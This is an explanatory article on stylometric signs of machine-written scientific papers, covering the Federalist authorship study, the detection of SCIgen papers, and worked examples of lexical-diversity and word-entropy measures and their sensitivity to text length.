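# Lexical diversity and repeated discourse markers as signs of machine-generated scientific writing

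## Stylometry and the suspicion of machine-written papers

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, scientists have suspected that large language models write a growing share of scientific papers. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports two signs of this in survey papers, which review existing work in a field. Papers suspected of being largely machine-written often had lower word entropy than papers known to be written by humans, meaning they relied more on a few common words. Several of the suspected papers also had successive paragraphs that opened with "Furthermore".

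### The method and its classic case

Lexical diversity and repeated discourse markers both belong to stylometry, which uses countable features of writing style to infer who or what wrote a text. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, describe the underlying assumption that every writer has an idiolect, a personal stock of words, fixed phrases, punctuation and grammatical habits that works rather like a fingerprint.

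The classic case is the *Federalist* papers, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the American constitution. Some later lists of authors attributed 12 of the essays to Hamilton, while others attributed them to Madison, and historians argued over them into the twentieth century. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) applied statistics to the dispute in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*.

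Mosteller had already tried sentence length with Frederick Williams in 1941, but Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59, too close to tell the two apart. Words tied to a topic did little better. The rate of "war" ranges from zero to more than 14 per thousand words within each man's papers, depending on whether the essay is about armies or voting. Function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, were steadier because writers need them whatever the topic. The best of them was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand, so a 2,000-word essay by Hamilton would contain about six and one by Madison usually none.

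Mosteller and Wallace turned such counts into a test of authorship by giving each word a weight and adding up the weighted rates, with the weights chosen so that the sum came out high for Hamilton and low for Madison. They picked the words and weights on one half of the papers of known authorship (23 by Hamilton, 25 by Madison) and tested them on the other half, since words usually separate authors less well in new texts than in the texts used to select them. They applied the test to the disputed essays only after this check. From this and a second analysis, which used Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence), they concluded that Madison wrote all 12.

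It was a relatively easy problem because there were only two candidates, both had left plenty of undisputed writing, and they wrote at the same time for the same purpose. Someone who suspects that a survey paper is machine-written has to compare a researcher whose habits may be unknown with dozens of possible models, whose style may change with the instructions and with each new release.

### Tokens, types and openers

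A short invented passage is enough to show what stylometry counts:

> The method reduces the error. Furthermore, the method reduces the cost. However, the cost of the data remains high.

Tokens are all the words in a text, counting repeats, and types are the different words. The passage has 19 tokens but only 11 types, because "the" occurs six times and "method", "reduces" and "cost" twice each. (A program that treats "The" and "the" as different words would find 12 types, so texts should be counted by the same rules when they are compared.) A discourse marker is a word or phrase that signals how one statement relates to another. Here, "Furthermore" marks an addition and "However" a contrast. A sentence opener is the first word or phrase of a sentence, whether or not it is a discourse marker, so the openers are "The", "Furthermore" and "However". The paragraph opener is the opener of the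 first sentence, "The".

If the last sentence becomes "The cost of the data, however, remains high," the passage still has 19 tokens and 11 types, each as frequent as before, so its word entropy and its ratio of types to tokens stay the same. But one fewer sentence begins with a discourse marker. A paper can therefore show either of the two signs that Lin and colleagues reported without the other.

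### How researchers caught SCIgen

Machine-made papers are older than language models. In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, students at MIT, wrote SCIgen, a program that produces random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations. On the project's page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, they wrote that their aim was amusement, but that the papers could also be submitted to conferences they suspected of having low standards. One such conference accepted a SCIgen paper that April without reviewing it, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*.

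SCIgen uses a hand-written context-free grammar, in effect a list of sentence frames with slots and a list of words or phrases that can fill each slot. The program picks a frame at random, then a filler for every slot. Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, illustrate the principle with a parody of Churchill's wartime speech. The frame "We shall … in the …", with six verbs and six nouns to choose from, gives 36 different clauses from 16 words. SCIgen's lists are much longer, but however many papers it generates, it can use only the words its makers typed in.

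Labbé and colleagues showed that limit by averaging the number of distinct words (types) in stretches of 10,000 tokens from real computer-science papers, SCIgen papers, and papers generated by SCIgen's adaptations to physics and mathematics.

| Texts | Types per 10,000 tokens | Mean sentence length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human computer-science papers | 2,178 | 17.3 |
| SCIgen | 1,539 | 13.7 |
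| scigen-physics | 1,433 | 11.6 |
| Mathgen | 1,254 | 9.0 |

Real authors used about a third more distinct words than SCIgen. The number also varies between people (Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses contained 2,022 distinct words and Tony Blair's speeches 2,277), but SCIgen used far fewer than any of them.

To place individual papers, Labbé and colleagues used an inter-textual distance. For two texts A and B, with the longer one scaled down to the length of the shorter, it is

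D(A, B) = Σ |Fᵢ(A) − Fᵢ(B)| / (N(A) + N(B)),

where Fᵢ is the number of times type i occurs, N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over every type in either text. Take "The method reduces the error" and "the method reduces the cost". They differ by one "error" and one "cost", so the distance is 2/10, or 0.2, and four tokens out of five are indeed common to both. SCIgen papers lay on average 0.62 from real ones. When a clustering program joined the closest texts first and then the next closest, the SCIgen papers collected on a branch of their own, as papers by a single author on a single topic would. With the help of this method Cyril and Dominique Labbé found 85 published SCIgen papers, a count that *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) dates to 2013.

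Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy (2010), in *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text*, used keywords to detect generated papers, reasoning that a real paper sticks to its subject. From each paper they kept only the nouns, the adjectives and the words that their software did not recognise, which were often technical terms, and computed three scores. The first measured how often keywords from the title and abstract recurred in the body, the second did the same for words from the reference list, and the third divided the count of the ten most frequent keywords by the count of all the others. The classifier then gave each paper the label that most of its three nearest neighbours had. In a test on 100 SCIgen papers and 100 papers from arXiv, the server where scientists post work before peer review, it caught every SCIgen paper and wrongly flagged two human ones. One of these, by the mathematician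 Peter Scholze, later a Fields medallist, had a very short abstract and a great many formulas.

This test treated repetition as a sign of a human author. Real papers kept returning to their main keywords, and a paper that did not looked machine-made. Labbé and colleagues, by contrast, found that the machine reused its words. Both findings can be true of SCIgen, which recycles one stock of frames and jargon across all its papers but picks each buzzword afresh, so no subject emerges within a paper. Repetition can therefore suggest either a human or a machine author, depending on which words are counted.

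In 2014 publishers withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, searched for the remaining ones with a detector for grammar-generated text and found 243 from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but the other 197 were still available without any warning. The detector's precision was 83.6%, so roughly one in six of the papers it flagged did not come from SCIgen, even though it targeted a single program whose code anyone can download.

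### How a language model writes

*Measuring Global Similarity between Texts* (2014) pointed out that the word-count distance worked because SCIgen's vocabulary was poor, and predicted that makers of fake papers would find better tools. Text from a Markov chain, an old technique, already escaped the test. The chain picks each word according to how often it followed the previous one or two in a body of real text. In Blair's speeches "majority of" occurs 246 times and "majority of people" 69 times, so after "majority of" the chain writes "people" with probability 69/246, or 0.28. Labbé and colleagues ran their clustering on the output of a chain trained on Obama's addresses. It was grouped with the real addresses, from which all its words came, though any human reader could see that it was gibberish.

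A large language model also picks the next word from a set of probabilities, but it computes them with a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text and takes thousands of preceding words into account, so its output makes sense. (Strictly, it picks pieces of words, which engineers also call tokens; in stylometry a token is a whole running word.) If the program always takes the most probable word, the text drifts into stock phrases and may start to repeat itself. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, rarer words appear about as often as in human writing. Developers then train the model further on people's preferences between answers, which makes wording like that of the preferred answers more probable. Raters who like orderly exposition could push a model towards a few safe connectives such as "Furthermore", while raters who dislike repeated words could push it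 towards synonyms and a more varied vocabulary than most people use. The process can therefore make vocabulary more or less varied, and one model may differ from its successor.

The expectation that machine-generated text has a poor vocabulary came from early measurements. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, reviewed 44 studies and found near-unanimous agreement that generated text is less lexically diverse than human text; only two studies reported the reverse. But 25 of the 44 used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and only nine tried more than one wording of the prompt. The studies therefore largely agreed about the behaviour of one early model under one set of instructions per study.

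Dentella and colleagues show how much the prompt affects a model's style. They compared 100 human texts, half of them college essays and half Wikipedia entries, with 200 texts that ChatGPT-3.5 produced on the same topics. Like Mosteller and Wallace, they relied on function words, measuring the rates of 27 of them. ChatGPT used fewer function words overall but more of "and", which distinguished its texts especially from the human essays. Under one prompt, its essays and encyclopedia entries were indistinguishable on the main dimension of style; under another they differed clearly, though less than the human ones did. Within each kind of text, this one model's output varied about as much as the work of many human authors, which Dentella and colleagues had not expected. This is hard to reconcile with treating a generator as a single author with a consistent style, an assumption that had worked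 well against SCIgen. Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, still uses function words among other features in the prototype detectors he has been building to pick out submissions that deserve a closer human look (Singh 2025).

### Generated, edited and human text

A paper either came from SCIgen or did not. Language models have made the distinction less clear, and the term "AI papers" often covers kinds of text that need separate names. AI-generated text is text that a model wrote from a prompt. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model revised, for instance to correct the English of a second-language writer. Human text is text that a person wrote without a model's help.

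The difference between edited and generated papers matters for fairness, since many people who object to generated papers don't object to edited ones. Singh counts tools that clean up the prose of non-native speakers among the benign uses. Some conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a language model, according to *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for scientific text. The version of the detector that classified text only as human or machine could not tell polished human text from generated text, so its developers trained another with a separate class for each. They made the 71,031 polished examples by having a model rewrite human passages once for fluency and clarity. Real authors may edit less uniformly, accepting some suggestions, rejecting others and running a paragraph through the model several times.

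People also revise machine drafts. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) therefore uses four classes, and separates human text that a model polished from model text that people altered to hide its origin. People can also revise model text honestly. In their proposals for disclosure, Lin and colleagues imagine a paper for which GPT-4 drafted a first overview of the literature and the authors then substantially revised it. The paper's ideas and wording would have different origins, and word counts measure only the wording.

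Generation and editing also seem to leave different traces. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) studied eight language models and five domains of writing. Generated text had higher entropy and lexical diversity than human text, the opposite of what the early studies would suggest. Text that a model had edited had lower entropy and slightly higher diversity than its human source. If Lin and colleagues define entropy the same way, the low values in the suspect survey papers look more like a sign of editing than of generation. This is weak evidence, though, because the stylistic features that Shan and colleagues tested distinguished edited text from generated text much better than from ordinary human writing.

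## Lexical diversity and how it is measured

Lexical diversity is the extent to which a text uses different words rather than repeating the same ones. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, describes more than a century of attempts to measure it reliably, with contradictory results. Whether a machine-written paper has a poor or a rich vocabulary depends partly on how diversity is measured.

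Several other properties of a text's wording are easy to confuse with diversity. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns, main verbs and adjectives, rather than grammar. Lexical sophistication is how rare or advanced the words are. Phrase repetition is the reuse of whole sequences of words. The passage about the method, the error and the cost in the previous section has 10 content words among its 19 tokens, if "Furthermore" and "However" count as grammatical words, so its density is 0.53. Changing "high" to "exorbitant" makes the vocabulary more sophisticated, but the passage still has 11 types and the same density. Changing "the method reduces the cost" to "the cost reduces the method" leaves the frequency of every word as it was, so diversity, density and sophistication all stay the same, but the passage no longer repeats the phrase "the method reduces the".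 (The new sentence is also nonsense, which none of these measures can detect.)

Lexical diversity helped Shan and colleagues recognise generated text. Lexical density helped little with this, but it was their strongest sign of editing.

### The type-token ratio and the length problem

The oldest measure of diversity is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of types V divided by the number of tokens N:

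TTR = V / N

Here is a passage of 16 tokens:

> The sensor records the signal, and the filter cleans the signal. The sensor needs the filter.

The passage has 16 tokens and eight types ("the" six times, "sensor", "signal" and "filter" twice each, and four other words once each), so its TTR is 8/16, or 0.5. Writing the passage out twice in a row doubles the tokens to 32 but adds no types, so the TTR halves to 0.25.

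Copying a passage is an extreme case because it adds no new words, but the ratio also falls as ordinary text gets longer. At the start of a text, almost every word is new. Within a few sentences the writer has used "the", "of", "and" and the main nouns of the topic, and after that most tokens repeat an earlier type. New types appear less and less often, so the vocabulary grows more slowly than the text.

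TTR generally falls as a text gets longer, so it is not a fair way to compare the vocabulary range of texts of very different lengths. In the 10,000-token samples that Labbé and colleagues took from human computer-science papers, the TTR was 0.22. *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts* (Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara, 2015) reports 34,359 types in the 325,692 tokens of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, a TTR of 0.11, and 137,466 types in a corpus of nearly 23 million tokens from the 1987 *Wall Street Journal*, a TTR of 0.006.

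The effect of text length can also reverse a comparison between two texts of nearly the same length. At equal length, Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* is more varied than his earlier *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In its first 26,505 words, the length of the earlier book, each distinct word appears 9.71 times on average, compared with 10.00 times in *Alice*. Over the whole of the later book, which is somewhat longer, the average rises to 10.09, so it looks slightly less varied. Comparing the TTR of a 4,000-word paper with that of an 8,000-word paper raises the same problem.

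The earliest remedies changed the formula. Guiraud's R divides V by the square root of N, and Herdan's C is log V / log N, which would stay constant if vocabulary always grew as the same power of text length. Vocabulary doesn't grow that way, so neither remedy works well. The table shows how these and the later measures change when the sensor passage appears twice instead of once.

| Measure | Once (16 tokens) | Twice (32 tokens) |
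|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Guiraud's R | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Herdan's C | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| MATTR, 8-word window | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| HD-D, 8-word samples | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Yule's K (higher means less varied) | 1,406 | 1,719 |

### Measures that correct for length

Michael Covington and Joe McFall devised the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which compares all texts at one fixed length. A program computes the TTR of the first 50 words, moves this window along by one word, computes the TTR again, and carries on to the end of the text. The score is the mean of all these ratios. A text of N tokens has N − n + 1 windows of n tokens each, so

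MATTR = Σ Vᵢ / (n × (N − n + 1)),

where Vᵢ is the number of types in window i. With an eight-word window, the sensor passage has nine windows containing 6, 7, 6, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 types. They add up to 53, and 53/72 is 0.74.

The doubled passage scores almost the same, as it should with a measure independent of length. This is also a weakness, because repetition separated by more than the window length does not affect the score. If a paper's conclusion repeats its introduction almost word for word, the paper's 50-word MATTR will be about as high as if the author had written a new, equally varied conclusion.

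MATTR also gives less weight to words near the beginning and end of a text, because they fall into fewer windows; the first word falls into only one. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, demonstrates this with an artificial five-word text in which one word occurs once and another four times. With a three-word window, MATTR is 0.44 if the single word stands first or last and 0.67 if it stands in the middle. In an artificial 200-word text with a 50-word window, moving a block of 48 words that each occur once from an end to the middle raised the score from 0.18 to 0.34. Real texts are less lopsided, but among 180 texts by learners of Italian, Bestgen found many with noticeably more words of this kind at the ends than in the middle, and many with fewer. With a 50-word window, the 49 words at each end hardly matter in a 6,000-word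 paper, where they make up less than 2% of the text, but they are almost half of a 200-word abstract.

The user also has to choose the window size. In the *MATTR User Manual*, written for the first MATTR program, Covington (2007) suggested 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and a window as long as the shortest text for estimating the size of the writer's vocabulary. Studies of language learners usually use 50 words, but the default in the R package koRpus is 100 (R Documentation, *MATTR*). Since TTR falls with length, a longer window normally gives a lower score, so a MATTR value means little unless the paper reports the window size.

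The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words a text runs before its TTR drops below 0.72. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010), by McCarthy and Jarvis, tested it against its main rivals. The program reads from the first word and recomputes the TTR with each new word. When the ratio falls below 0.72, it closes the segment and starts a new one with the next word. In Bestgen's description, each segment has at least ten words, so that an early repeat of "the" does not close it. A leftover piece at the end counts as a fraction of a segment. If its TTR is 0.86, it has fallen halfway from 1 to 0.72 and counts as half. A 300-word text with three full segments and this remainder scores 300/3.5, or about 86 words. The program then repeats the process from the last word backwards and averages the two scores.

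A higher MTLD therefore means a more varied text. The score is a number of words, not a ratio. Its weakness is that the leftover segment's contribution is an estimate. Varied texts have fewer, longer segments, so the estimate has more effect on their scores, and Bestgen found that scores were least stable for the most varied texts. This makes MTLD less dependable for judging whether a suspect paper is unusually varied. MTLD is also unreliable for short texts. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a study of language models that play patients with depression, scores only conversations in which the simulated patient produced at least 100 words.

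HD-D, named after the hypergeometric distribution, discards word order altogether. Imagine writing each token of a text on a slip of paper, putting the slips in an urn and drawing 42 without putting any back. HD-D is the average TTR of all the samples that one could draw in this way. No drawing is necessary, because the probability that a type turns up at least once depends only on how often it occurs in the text:

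HD-D = (1/n) × Σ [1 − C(N − fᵢ, n) / C(N, n)],

where n is the size of the sample, fᵢ is the number of times type i occurs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. In samples of eight from the sensor passage, "the" is almost certain to appear (0.997), "sensor" has a probability of 0.77, and a word that occurs once has a probability of 0.5. The eight probabilities add up to 5.30 types, and dividing by eight gives 0.66.

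HD-D draws its samples from the whole text, so the distance between repeats does not affect it. This removes the problem of words near the ends, but it also means that HD-D is the same whether an author uses a word five times in one paragraph or once in each of five sections. Counter-intuitively, repeating a word that has appeared only once can raise HD-D, because the word becomes more likely to turn up in a sample of 42.

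The statistician Udny Yule proposed the oldest of these corrections, K, in 1944, hoping to identify authors with it. It depends on how likely two words picked at random from a text are to be the same:

K = 10,000 × (Σ fᵢ² − N) / N²

For the sensor passage, Σ fᵢ² is 36 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 52, so K is 10,000 × 36/256, about 1,406. A higher K means a less varied vocabulary. Real texts score far lower because they have many more types. K still changes with length in short texts, but Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara found it almost stable by about 10,000 tokens in books by single authors. They also recount an earlier test on English novels in which K was one of only two measures that stabilized.

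That stability comes from counting the common words and almost ignoring the rare ones. In the sensor passage, "the" accounts for 30 of the 36 units in the numerator. K therefore largely measures how often a writer uses a few grammatical words, which differs less between writers than Yule hoped. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara found that K separated natural language from program code but could not identify authors, which makes it a doubtful tool for distinguishing human writing from a model's.

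### How well the corrections work

Bestgen tested most of these measures on 188 essays by Asian learners of English, each cut to 240 words, and 223 essays by European learners, each cut to 400. In one of the four tests, Bestgen took samples of a half, a third or a quarter of each essay's words, spread evenly through the text and kept in order, and scored each sample. A measure that does not depend on length should give all of an essay's samples about the same score. Bestgen measured this agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the essays, so a value of 1 means that length makes no difference.

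HD-D scored above 0.999 in six of the eight combinations of test and data, and the averages for MATTR and MTLD were almost always above 0.90. TTR and reformulations of it, such as Guiraud's R and Herdan's C, did extremely badly. The length problem therefore has a solution, but studies of scientific papers that still report plain TTR for texts of different lengths don't use it.

But each of the successful measures requires choosing a setting, such as the window for MATTR, the sample size for HD-D or the threshold for MTLD. Bestgen rescored the essays with ten values of each setting and found that which of two essays was more varied sometimes depended on the value. Ecologists, who count species as linguists count types, had found the same problem by the 1970s. Small samples contain mostly common species and miss the rare ones that appear in large samples.

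The choice of setting has an uncertain effect on a study's conclusions. In the first set of essays, the correlation between MATTR and raters' judgments of quality fell from 0.39 with a 24-word window to 0.34 with a 240-word window, while the correlation for HD-D rose from 0.29 to 0.34 over the same range. Few such differences were statistically significant, and Bestgen thinks the effect may be limited. As a precaution, researchers can compute the measure at several settings and report whether the result changes.

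### Six dimensions of diversity

All of these measures count types and repeats. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, argue that this is only one part of what readers perceive as a varied vocabulary. They describe several dimensions, and measured six of them in a comparison of essays by ChatGPT and by people:

- **Volume** is the number of tokens.
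- **Abundance** is the number of types, with all forms of a word ("reduce", "reduces") counted as one.
- **Variety-repetition** is the proportion of different words to repeated ones, which they measure by MATTR with a 50-word window.
- **Evenness** is how equally the tokens are spread over the types, which they derive from Shannon's diversity index, a close relative of word entropy.
- **Disparity** is how much the words differ from one another in meaning.
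- **Dispersion** is how far apart the repeats of a word are. They count repeats within 20 words of each other, so a high count means low dispersion.

(Jarvis also lists a seventh, specialness, for particular words that make a text seem more varied, but the study left it out.)

The dimensions can disagree even in 12 words. Compare passage A:

> Big models make errors. Large models make mistakes. Huge models make blunders.

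with passage B:

> Nurses trust doctors. Farmers grow wheat. Doctors trust farmers. Nurses grow wheat.

| Dimension | Passage A | Passage B | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 12 tokens | 12 tokens | Equal |
| Abundance | 8 types | 6 types | A |
| Variety-repetition (TTR) | 0.67 | 0.50 | A |
| Evenness | Two words three times, six once | Every word twice | B |
| Dispersion (repeats within four words) | 4 | 1 | B |
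| Disparity | Near-synonyms | Unrelated meanings | B |

Passage A has more words but fewer ideas. A writer or model might produce such a passage by following the school advice never to use the same word twice.

Which passage has more disparity depends on how one computes it. Kendro and colleagues use WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and take the mean number of words in a text that share a meaning. "Big" and "large" share a meaning, as do "error" and "mistake", so this number would be higher for passage A. Kendro and colleagues treat higher values as greater diversity, although they describe disparity as the degree of difference between words. Their disparity scores are therefore better read as a sign of how many synonyms a text uses.

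Changing the window length can reverse the ranking of the same two passages. With a window that covers all 12 words, A is more varied, by 0.67 to 0.50. With a five-word window, the MATTR is 0.90 for A and 0.98 for B, because "models" and "make" recur every four words in A, while the repeats in B are mostly further apart.

### Diversity within a paper and across papers

A measure applied to one paper cannot show whether other papers use the same words. Suppose ten abstracts have 200 tokens and 120 types each, giving each a TTR of 0.6. If all ten use the same 120 words, the pool of 2,000 tokens has a TTR of 0.06. If they share 40 words and each has 80 of its own, the pool has 840 types and a TTR of 0.42.

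The distinction matters for language models because thousands of authors use the same few models. If a model suggested the same synonyms to all of them, each paper could become more varied while the literature as a whole became more uniform. Kendro and colleagues cite two studies that point this way. One found that the abstracts of non-native writers had become markedly more diverse. The other found that the language of abstracts by native and non-native writers had grown more alike.

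Researchers usually measure diversity across texts by pooling them. *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) applies HD-D, MTLD and another length-corrected index to pools of titles, and *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) computes MTLD for single dialogues and for a whole set of them. MATTR is a poor choice for a pool of full papers because, with a 50-word window, nearly every window lies inside a single paper. The score is therefore close to the average for the individual papers and would barely change if they all shared one vocabulary. Counting the types in large samples of equal size, as Labbé and colleagues did, avoids this problem as long as each sample includes the same number of papers.

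### What counts as a word

Even a perfect formula would give different answers depending on how the text was prepared, and scientific papers are harder to prepare than essays.

*Lemmatising* means reducing each word to its dictionary form. The sentence "The models reduce errors, and the model reduces the error" has ten tokens. It has eight types and a TTR of 0.8 before lemmatising, and five types and a TTR of 0.5 after. Kendro and colleagues lemmatised their essays. Bestgen did not, and counted "be", "is" and "was" as three types, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

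Some programs count punctuation marks as tokens. Counting the comma and the two full stops in the sensor passage raises its TTR from 0.50 to 0.53, because they add two types and only three tokens. In a long text, counting punctuation lowers the ratio, because a few marks recur hundreds of times.

Formulas can raise or lower the score. Splitting them into symbols lowers it, because "x" and "=" become some of the most common words in the paper. Keeping each formula whole raises it, because almost every one is a new type. Deleting formulas avoids both problems but leaves broken sentences such as "where is the", and a mathematical paper may have little text left. Program listings lower the score, as Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara's finding about code would suggest. Text extracted from PDF files can contain words split at the end of a line, and each half may count as a new type.

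Reference lists consist mostly of surnames, titles and page numbers, many of which occur only once. Including them makes a paper's vocabulary look more varied, especially in survey papers, which may cite hundreds of works. This would partly hide the limited vocabulary that people look for in machine-written surveys. A careful comparison excludes reference lists and treats in-text citations the same way in every paper.

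Technical terms are hard to remove from a text before measuring its lexical diversity. An author writing about graph neural networks has to repeat that term, because a synonym would confuse the reader. A paper on a single narrow method will therefore repeat more of its words than a survey of twenty methods, whether people or machines wrote them. Programs may also differ in how they count a term such as "graph neural network", treating it as one token or as three.

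## The entropy of a text's word distribution

Lin and colleagues reported low word entropy in suspect survey papers, not a low type-token ratio. The ratio depends only on how many different words a text contains, while entropy also depends on how evenly the text spreads its tokens over them. Claude Shannon introduced the formula in 1948, in his mathematical theory of communication:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

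where p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are the word w, and the sum runs over all the types. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Here is a passage of 16 tokens and eight types:

> Small birds eat seeds. Large birds eat fish. Small birds eat insects. Large birds eat mice.

| Words | Count of each | p(w) | −log₂ p(w) | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds, eat | 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.00 |
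| small, large | 2 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.75 |
| seeds, fish, insects, mice | 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Total | 16 | 1 | | 2.75 |

The 2.75 bits are the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a token picked at random from the passage, if the questions are chosen as well as possible. The best first question is whether the word is "birds" or "eat". If it is, one more question settles it. If not, the next question is whether it is "small" or "large", and so on. "Birds" and "eat" take two questions, "small" and "large" three, and the rest four.

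The sensor passage in the previous section has the same TTR, 0.5, but slightly lower entropy, 2.66 bits, because "the" makes up six of its 16 tokens. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, give a starker example, using ten-word texts in a language with only two words. All have a TTR of 0.2, but the entropy is 1 bit if each word occurs five times, 0.72 bits if the counts are two and eight, and 0.47 bits if they are one and nine.

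Writing the bird passage out twice halves its TTR, as it did for the sensor passage, but leaves every p(w) the same, so the entropy stays at 2.75 bits. Neither measure depends on word order, so sentence openers affect entropy only as a few more tokens among thousands.

### Normalized entropy

A text with more types can have a higher entropy. Eight equally frequent words give 3 bits and 16 give 4, and the maximum for V types is log₂ V. Dividing a text's entropy by this maximum gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1. For the bird passage, this is 2.75/3, or 0.92. *Complexity measurement of natural and artificial languages* (2013) obtains the same normalization in one step by using V as the base of the logarithm.

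Normalized entropy measures how flat the word distribution is, and a flat distribution can be very repetitive. "Buy now. Buy now. Buy now." uses its two words equally often, so its normalized entropy is 1, the maximum. In the previous section's example of near-synonyms, passage A, about big, large and huge models, has eight types and passage B, about nurses, doctors and farmers, has six. Plain entropy is higher for A (2.79 versus 2.58 bits), but normalized entropy is higher for B (1 versus 0.93).

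Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, ran into the same problem with real prose. Their program scores web pages as possible sources for AI search engines, and one of its 11 components is normalized entropy, computed without function words and very short words. A marketing paragraph full of sentences like "Our platform helps your business grow" had 3.38 bits over 13 types, and a technical paragraph of 50 words had 5.41 bits over 43 types. Their normalized entropies were 0.91 and 0.998. The component also includes a small bonus for vocabulary size, and 84% of the pages in the test set reached the component's maximum score. A study of suspect papers that reports only normalized entropy could miss a poor vocabulary.

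### Why short texts score too low

A text's entropy is usually used to estimate the entropy of the vocabulary its writer draws on. The estimate is too low on average, and the shorter the text, the larger the error. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but two tosses give a measured entropy of 0 if they match and 1 bit if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits, half the true value. Similarly, a short text leaves out most of the words its writer knows, so the words it includes make up too large a share of it.

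The simplest remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds

(V − 1) / 2N

to the measured entropy, where N is the number of tokens. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.443 bits. For the two coin tosses the correction is 1/4 of a nat, or 0.36 bits, which brings the average up from 0.5 to 0.86. An abstract of 200 words with 120 types needs about 0.43 bits, and a survey of 10,000 words with 2,000 types only about 0.14. If the two had the same measured entropy, the abstract would come out nearly 0.3 bits higher after correction.

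Even this correction is too small for word distributions. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) defines V in the correction as the number of possible outcomes, which is two for a coin but unknown for a writer's vocabulary. In practice, researchers have to use the number of types they observe. The abstract's 120 types limit its entropy to log₂ 120, or 6.91 bits, so the corrected value cannot exceed 7.34 bits. The curve that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues fitted to some 41,000 English books gives a little over 10 bits. No single author has the vocabulary of 41,000 books, but the gap is far larger than the correction.

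Arora and colleagues tested how well several formulas recover a known entropy. They took word frequencies from English, German, Dutch, Mongolian and Tagalog, treated them as the true distribution, and drew samples of 100 to 100,000 words. The uncorrected formula did worse than nearly every alternative at every sample size. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives extra weight to words that a sample of the given size would probably miss, was best below about 2,000 words, but it overestimated entropy on large samples and eventually did worse than the uncorrected formula. With more data, the Bayesian estimator NSB was generally best.

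The choice of entropy estimator can change a study's findings. Arora and colleagues repeated earlier work on whether the grammatical gender of nouns for inanimate things is linked to the adjectives used with them. Researchers measure this link as a difference between two entropies. With NSB instead of the uncorrected formula, the measured link fell from 20% of its possible maximum to 11% in Italian, and from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish. The effect was still statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

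Word entropy depends on text length even in long papers. *The word entropy of natural languages* (2016) measured how much text is needed for the entropy to stabilize in 21 languages. For entropy computed from word frequencies alone, English needed about 30,000 words and the average across languages was 38,000. Most papers are much shorter, so a raw comparison of entropy between an abstract and a survey, or between two surveys of very different lengths, mostly reflects the difference in length.

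The usual precaution is to cut all texts to the same number of words. This doesn't remove the error, which is larger for the text with more types, so the comparison will tend to understate the difference between a rich vocabulary and a poor one. In *Studying Lexical Dynamics and Language Change via Generalized Entropies*, Koplenig, Wolfer and Müller-Spitzer studied 237 million words published between 1947 and 2017. They found that entropy-based measures of how similar two bodies of text are depend heavily on length, and that the standard ways of sampling do not solve this. This matters most for studies that pool papers by year to track how the vocabulary shifts.

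### Length moves TTR and entropy in opposite directions

A longer text has a lower TTR but a higher measured entropy, because its additional types spread the distribution more widely. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues cut random fragments of increasing length from six collections of books, web pages and tweets in English, Spanish and Turkish, each with over a billion words. In every collection, TTR fell and entropy rose as the fragments grew. The two measures are therefore negatively related across texts of different lengths, though at a fixed length they rise and fall together.

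Dividing entropy by its maximum does not help here, because the normalized value also varies with text length. The formula that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues derived implies that this value approaches 0.5 for very long texts. Their figures for English books give about 0.48, compared with more than 0.9 for the short passages above.

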